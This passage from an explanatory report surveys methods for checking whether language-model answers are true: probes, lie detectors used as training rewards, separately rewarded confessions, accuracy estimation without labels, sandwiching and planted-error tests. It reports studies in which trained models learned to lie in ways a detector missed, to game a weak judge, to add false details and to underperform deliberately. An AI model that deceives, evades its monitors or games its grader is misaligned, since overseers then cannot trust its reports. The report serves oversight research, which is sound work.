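A frozen copy can't prevent a model from finding words that the probes wrongly score highly. It also preserves the original model's mistaken beliefs, which the probes might reward as corrections. Errors in Gemini's labels could also affect the probes, and the researchers used nearly the same Gemini set-up to measure the final result. If training taught Gemma to repeat Gemini's mistakes, that would then look like an improvement. The researchers checked labels by hand to reduce this risk.

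### Training with a lie detector

The reward in *Features as Rewards* did not favour invented claims over true ones. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied the harder case in which a lie can be rewarded more than the truth. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one contradicting the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

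Under one training method, models trained with lie detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies ended up lying in over 85% of their answers. Simulated raters preferred a lie unless the detector flagged it, with an undetected lie worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If a detector catches 60% of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.2 points, so it would do better to tell the truth. But the trained models had learned to produce mainly lies that the detector missed.

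Three conditions separated honest outcomes from deceptive ones:

- **The detector's sensitivity.** With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in only 8% of its answers.
- **Freedom to experiment.** The deceptive models had learned from scores on answers they wrote themselves. Models that learned from a fixed set of answer pairs lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.
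- **Distance from the original model.** A strong penalty for departing from an honest starting model pushed lying towards zero, even when the detector caught only about 70% of lies.

The detector scored only the ready-made answers, using the original model's activations. The trained models still learned to evade it, so reading activations from a frozen copy isn't enough to prevent evasion when the reward favours undetected lies. The experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and lies that contradicted facts in the prompt. Cundy and Gleave are unsure what would happen with much larger models. Detectors work better on larger models, but those models might also need fewer examples to learn a detector's weaknesses.

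#### Random and systematic mistakes

A check's accuracy before training may be a poor guide to how well it works once models are trained against it. In a programming task, Wong and colleagues compared real probes and judge models with simulated checks whose mistakes were random. A simulated check that was right only 70% of the time worked at least as well as real checks that had been equally or more accurate before training. Real checks tend to repeat the same kind of mistake, which gives a model a pattern to learn that random mistakes don't.

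A second judge may not reveal the problem, because different models seem to share weaknesses, as with voting. In three training runs against one judge model, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%.

Wong and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to write biographies, rewarding it for detail, accuracy and quality. It learned to add many false details. Penalties from a basic probe or judge didn't help. Together, a more capable judge, a cut-off that flagged more answers and easier subjects stopped the increase in false details, but a similarly improved probe had only a small effect. The probe had caught 68% of the false claims in its own training data, but only about 30% of the problem answers that emerged as the model trained.

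### Rewarding a confession separately

A reader could also ask a model whether its answer is correct, but training can change how it replies. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle 20 times in the same way, rewarding it for solving the puzzle but not for admitting failure. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Even tiny differences in how computers rounded numbers could greatly change the admission rate. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore differ widely in how often they admit errors.

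OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty directly. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking is prompted to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed them and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that was rewarded for cheating can therefore admit it without losing that reward, and earn a further reward for the admission.

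The judge that scores confessions is imperfect too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing is usually easier than defending a lie. If a false denial has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, confessing has the higher expected score as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. That seems likely, because a confession points to a specific failure, which is easier to verify than a whole answer.

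OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge to grade both answers and confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, but the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to get high scores from the judge without following the instructions. Its confessions still became more honest, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of these failures.

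Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about one violation in five. Later training made confessions more complete on most tests, but Barak and colleagues found an apparent decline on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of the missed cases on that test, the confessions acknowledged the wrong answers but not the attempt to avoid a high score.

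OpenAI reports that when a model failed to confess, the cause was almost always unclear instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Rewarding confessions separately can encourage a model to admit that it took a shortcut or said something it knew was false, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

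## How can a check be tested when nobody can mark the answers?

Almost all the accuracy figures and AUROCs so far came from comparing a check's verdicts with labels. Someone working on a subject without labels can see only the verdicts and how often different checks agree. That isn't enough to work out how accurate the checks are, because the same verdicts could come from good or bad checks.

### Same verdicts, different accuracy

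Suppose three checkers each judge 1,000 statements, half of them true. In the "independent slips" case, each checker is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so on average they agree on 82% of the statements (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

In the "shared belief" case, the checkers report a belief they all hold, perhaps because they learned it from the same text. The belief is right for 60% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones. Each checker again slips 10% of the time, now by reporting the opposite of the belief. Two checkers still agree 82% of the time. But each checker is right only 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), because it must either report a correct belief or slip on an incorrect one.

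| | Independent slips | Shared belief |
|---|---|---|
| All three say "true" | 365 | 365 |
| All three say "false" | 365 | 365 |
| The checkers disagree | 270 | 270 |
| Accuracy of each checker | 90% | 58% |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 99.9% | 60% |

The 270 disagreements also break down identically in both cases, with 45 statements for each of the six ways that three checkers can split. No analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish the two cases. Judging more statements or adding checkers that hold the same belief wouldn't help.

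### Calculating accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have estimated accuracy from agreement for decades. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) credits Dawid and Skene with perhaps the first treatment of the problem, in 1979. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) mentions many similar methods for assessing medical tests when there is no definitive test to compare them with.

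A simple version uses three checkers, each as accurate on true statements as on false ones. For each pair, subtract the share of disagreements from the share of agreements and call the result d. If errors are independent, d for checkers 1 and 2 equals (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. Three pairs give three equations, and solving them gives

2a₁ − 1 = √(d₁₂ × d₁₃ / d₂₃)

Suppose checkers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. The differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the right-hand side is 0.8 and checker 1 is 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% for checker 2 and 70% for checker 3. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, so we must also assume that the checkers are better than guessing. Dawid and Skene's method is more flexible because it gives each checker separate error rates for true and false statements. But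 *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that it also assumes the checkers' verdicts are independent once the true label is fixed.

In the shared-belief case, every pair has a difference of 0.64, so the formula gives each checker an accuracy of 90%, when the real figure is 58%. The 90% is how often each checker follows the shared belief, and it can be read as accuracy only if the checkers' errors are independent. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that this assumption may nearly hold for advisers who haven't communicated, or for algorithms with different designs or sources of information. Language models fit that description poorly, as the measurements of shared errors showed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were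 independent.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without the assumption, any share of the statements from 0% to 100% could be true, whatever the models answer. This is because the models might answer the same way whether a statement is true or false, and nothing in their answers rules this out. Assuming that true statements get at least as many "true" verdicts as false statements doesn't help, because the two numbers could still be equal.

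Outside evidence about a checker's error rates does help. Suppose a checker passes 70% of a model's answers, and labelled tests have established that it passes at least 90% of true answers and rejects at least 80% of false ones. The formula in the same paper then puts the share of true answers between 62.5% and 77.8%. If the share were higher, the true answers alone would push the pass rate above 70%.

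An expert could separate the two cases in the table by marking just 50 statements chosen at random. Each checker would be right on about 45 of them if the checkers' slips were independent, and on about 29 if they shared a belief.

### Why true examples are not enough

Textbooks are full of true statements, so these are easier to collect than labelled mistakes. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether a detector could learn from true statements alone.

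In their mathematical model, each possible "world" is a set of statements that would all be true if that world were real. The detector is given the possible worlds but not told which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce any particular statement. After each true statement it receives, it guesses whether the language model ever produces anything false. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, however late.

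This can fail because true examples can't rule out a world in which more statements are true. For example, imagine an endless numbered list of statements in which only the first is true, or only the first two, and so on, or all of them. The language model asserts the whole list, so it hallucinates unless every statement is true. Suppose we show the detector statement 1 over and over as a true example. It must eventually guess that the model hallucinates, or it would fail in the world where only statement 1 is true. We then show it statement 2 until it makes the same guess again, then statement 3, and so on. The detector ends up seeing the entire list, which means that every statement was true and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector kept guessing that it did.

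Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible only when a detector could work out from true examples which world is real, and earlier research had shown that few collections of worlds allow this. (Their own illustration seems to be a mistake. In it, each world contains the multiples of some number, and they say that no detector can succeed. But the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right world.)

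Labelled false statements make detection possible. If every statement eventually appears with a correct label, the detector can check whether the language model would produce any of those labelled false so far. It will catch a model that hallucinates, because one of the model's false statements will appear at some point, and it will never flag a model that doesn't. But because this detector only looks up statements that somebody has already marked, the theorem doesn't show that a check trained on some errors will recognise others.

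The formal model leaves out prompts, mislabelled examples and limits on computing time. Karbasi and colleagues argue that this strengthens their negative result, since real detection should be even harder. But the standard for a detector is also too strict, because it must eventually be right, in every possible world, about whether the language model makes any errors at all. The theorem doesn't rule out a check that catches most errors most of the time, and a real check may have other evidence, such as activations. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it would be easier to detect only whether the error rate exceeds a certain level.

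### Questions that experts can answer

Researchers test checks on cases where somebody knows which answers are wrong. One approach, called sandwiching, uses questions that experts can answer but the people using the check can't. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it, following a 2021 proposal by Cotra. The model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and clinicians would then judge it.

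Bowman and colleagues' first experiment used answer keys in place of experts. People answered 100 specialised exam questions, or 100 questions about long stories they had five minutes to read. Those who could chat with a model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these results and found that people did worse on the exam questions when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suggest that part of the gain came from a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects an error outside their own knowledge.

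In a new experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's direct answers were right on three of each person's four questions. After questioning the model, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every direct answer. Showing them arguments for both sides helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. A sandwiching test should therefore compare any check with accepting all of the model's answers.

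Researchers still use this design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to non-experts directing a stronger model, and the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues followed a similar plan. The design depends on experts being right, but the expert-written solutions to the physics problems at the start of this report contained errors. Also, a check that works on questions experts can answer may fail on questions they can't.

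### Planted errors

A researcher can also take a sound text, insert errors and count how many a check finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting necessary information. The best system then caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that it was missing.

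The best system made 512 comments in total, and nobody knows how many of the others were correct. Planting errors measures how many of them a check catches, but false alarms are harder to count because the original text may contain mistakes of its own. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), 90 planted errors were enough to estimate the share caught, but the researchers had to review 316 flagged problems by hand to learn how many were real.

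Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and also ran each check on unaltered copies. They used panels of models, along with computer algebra and code, to decide which objections to the unaltered copies were false alarms. The false-alarm rate was below 10% for most systems, but that figure depends partly on other models' judgement. The highest detection rates were 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. In astrophysics, the best system caught 82.2% of general problems, such as contradictions between sections, but only 46.7% of misrepresented citations.

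Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish errors that models make in ordinary use, errors that researchers provoke (for example, by withholding a document the model needs), and errors that researchers write or insert. They warn that success on inserted errors may not carry over to natural ones. Zubeldia and colleagues used models to plant errors, and a model asked to insert an error will presumably write something it would mark as wrong. Such a test is unlikely to include stable mistakes, which the model would mark as correct.

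Litvak considers correcting for this by assuming that poorly detected errors are more common than they look. If checks catch only 10% of planted errors of some type, one could multiply the number found in real papers by ten. But this correction doesn't work if the checks catch none, as with the seven omissions.

### Questions that time will answer

Researchers can test a label-free check on a model's forecasts. They run the check before the outcomes are known, and later, when anyone can mark the forecasts, they find out whether it worked.

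Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, did this with a check based on logic. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, at least one forecast must be wrong. Someone could sell a bet that pays $1 on each candidate for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The check measures inconsistency by the profit such a trader could guarantee under a more elaborate betting scheme. The researchers tested eight language models with ten rules of this kind, then compared the results with the models' accuracy on questions that had since been resolved.

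For some rules, including one about conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy exceeded 0.9. For other rules, consistency was little guide to accuracy. These correlations compare whole forecasting systems, so they may help a user choose a model but not identify which of its forecasts are wrong. They may arise because more capable models are better at both logic and forecasting. Adjusting one system's forecasts to make them more consistent did not make them more accurate.

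A more recent method, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), examined the model's reasoning when its forecasts conflicted, which improved both. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already score very well on two such measures, so the scores do little to distinguish between them.

Logical rules can expose errors even where nobody can judge the answers, because a model that breaks a rule must be wrong somewhere. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used them to find such errors, for example in a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. Obeying every rule does not show that a model is right, since its answers can be consistent and still false.

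Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that information from after the forecast date can leak into a forecasting test, for example if the model's training text already contains the outcome. Using questions that are still open reduces this risk, but each can be used only until it resolves (*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, 2026). Forecasts also differ from most questions a user might want to check, so a check that works for elections may not work for chemistry, where waiting usually won't supply the answer.

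### Cases where truth and a rival signal disagree

A test is more informative when it uses statements on which two explanations for a check's success predict different results. In the shared-belief case, each checker is right on 90% of the statements where the belief is right but only 10% where it is wrong. If the checkers instead made independent slips, each would be right on 90% of both groups. Ten labelled statements on which the suspected belief is wrong would therefore usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

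*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how badly an ordinary test can mislead. A Gemma model was trained to play a game in which it tells an ally whether a secret number is 0 or 1, but tells a rival the opposite. With allies, the true number and the answer the model is trained to give always match, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. On conversations with rivals, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.006, which means it ranked almost everything backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. In a separate test with a Llama model, two probes were perfect on conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

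The game is artificial, and the prompt states the secret number, so the successful probe may only have found a copy of it. The approach also protects only against rival signals that someone has thought of, and it requires knowing the truth in cases where the rival signal conflicts with it. Ying and colleagues built such cases for what a user expects to hear, and Canavan and colleagues built them for political leaning.

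### Failures that nobody notices

A check can stop working without any sign. The three checkers in the table disagree on 270 statements both when their accuracy is 90% and when it is 58%, so a user who investigates disagreements would see the same number in either case.

Ordinary use doesn't reveal the problem either. People tend to look again at answers that a check has flagged, so they find false alarms and can learn that the check is too strict. They seldom re-examine answers that passed, so they rarely learn that it is too lenient unless a missed error causes visible trouble.

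The most direct remedy is to have an expert mark a random sample of the answers that passed the check. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random audits and continued monitoring when a model acts as the judge. The sample has to be fairly large, because if an expert finds no errors in 100 passed answers, the real error rate could still be about 3%. It takes less work to mix in some answers already known to be wrong, much as the DeepFact researchers hid known claims among those they gave to specialists. This can reveal that a check has stopped catching errors of that type, but not of other types.

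### What to report about a check

A single detection rate doesn't show which kinds of error a check catches. A rate of 80% could mean that the check catches most errors of every kind, or that it catches every unstable guess and no stable mistakes. Researchers should therefore report separate results for unstable guesses, stable mistakes, known falsehoods and questions the model can't answer, and state if they didn't test any of these.

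A report of such a test should also give the base rate, meaning how common errors were in the test and how common they are likely to be in use. The detector in *HalluPeer* (2026), which looks for false statements in reviews of scientific papers, learned only from inserted errors. It found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real reviews, which is good evidence that this kind of training can carry over to real errors. But its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the detector raised about 252 false alarms, and only about one flag in 14 pointed to a real error.

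Finally, readers need to know how closely the test matched the intended use. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector's performance on a particular test set, so a report should explain where the labels came from and how the researchers chose the cut-off. Differences in subject, answer length and the model being checked can all affect the score. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* shows that a judge's error rates on one AI agent can't in general be assumed to hold for another, because they can depend on the records of each agent's work that the judge reads. Where the labelled cases don't cover the intended use, it recommends reporting a range of possible values instead of a single corrected figure.
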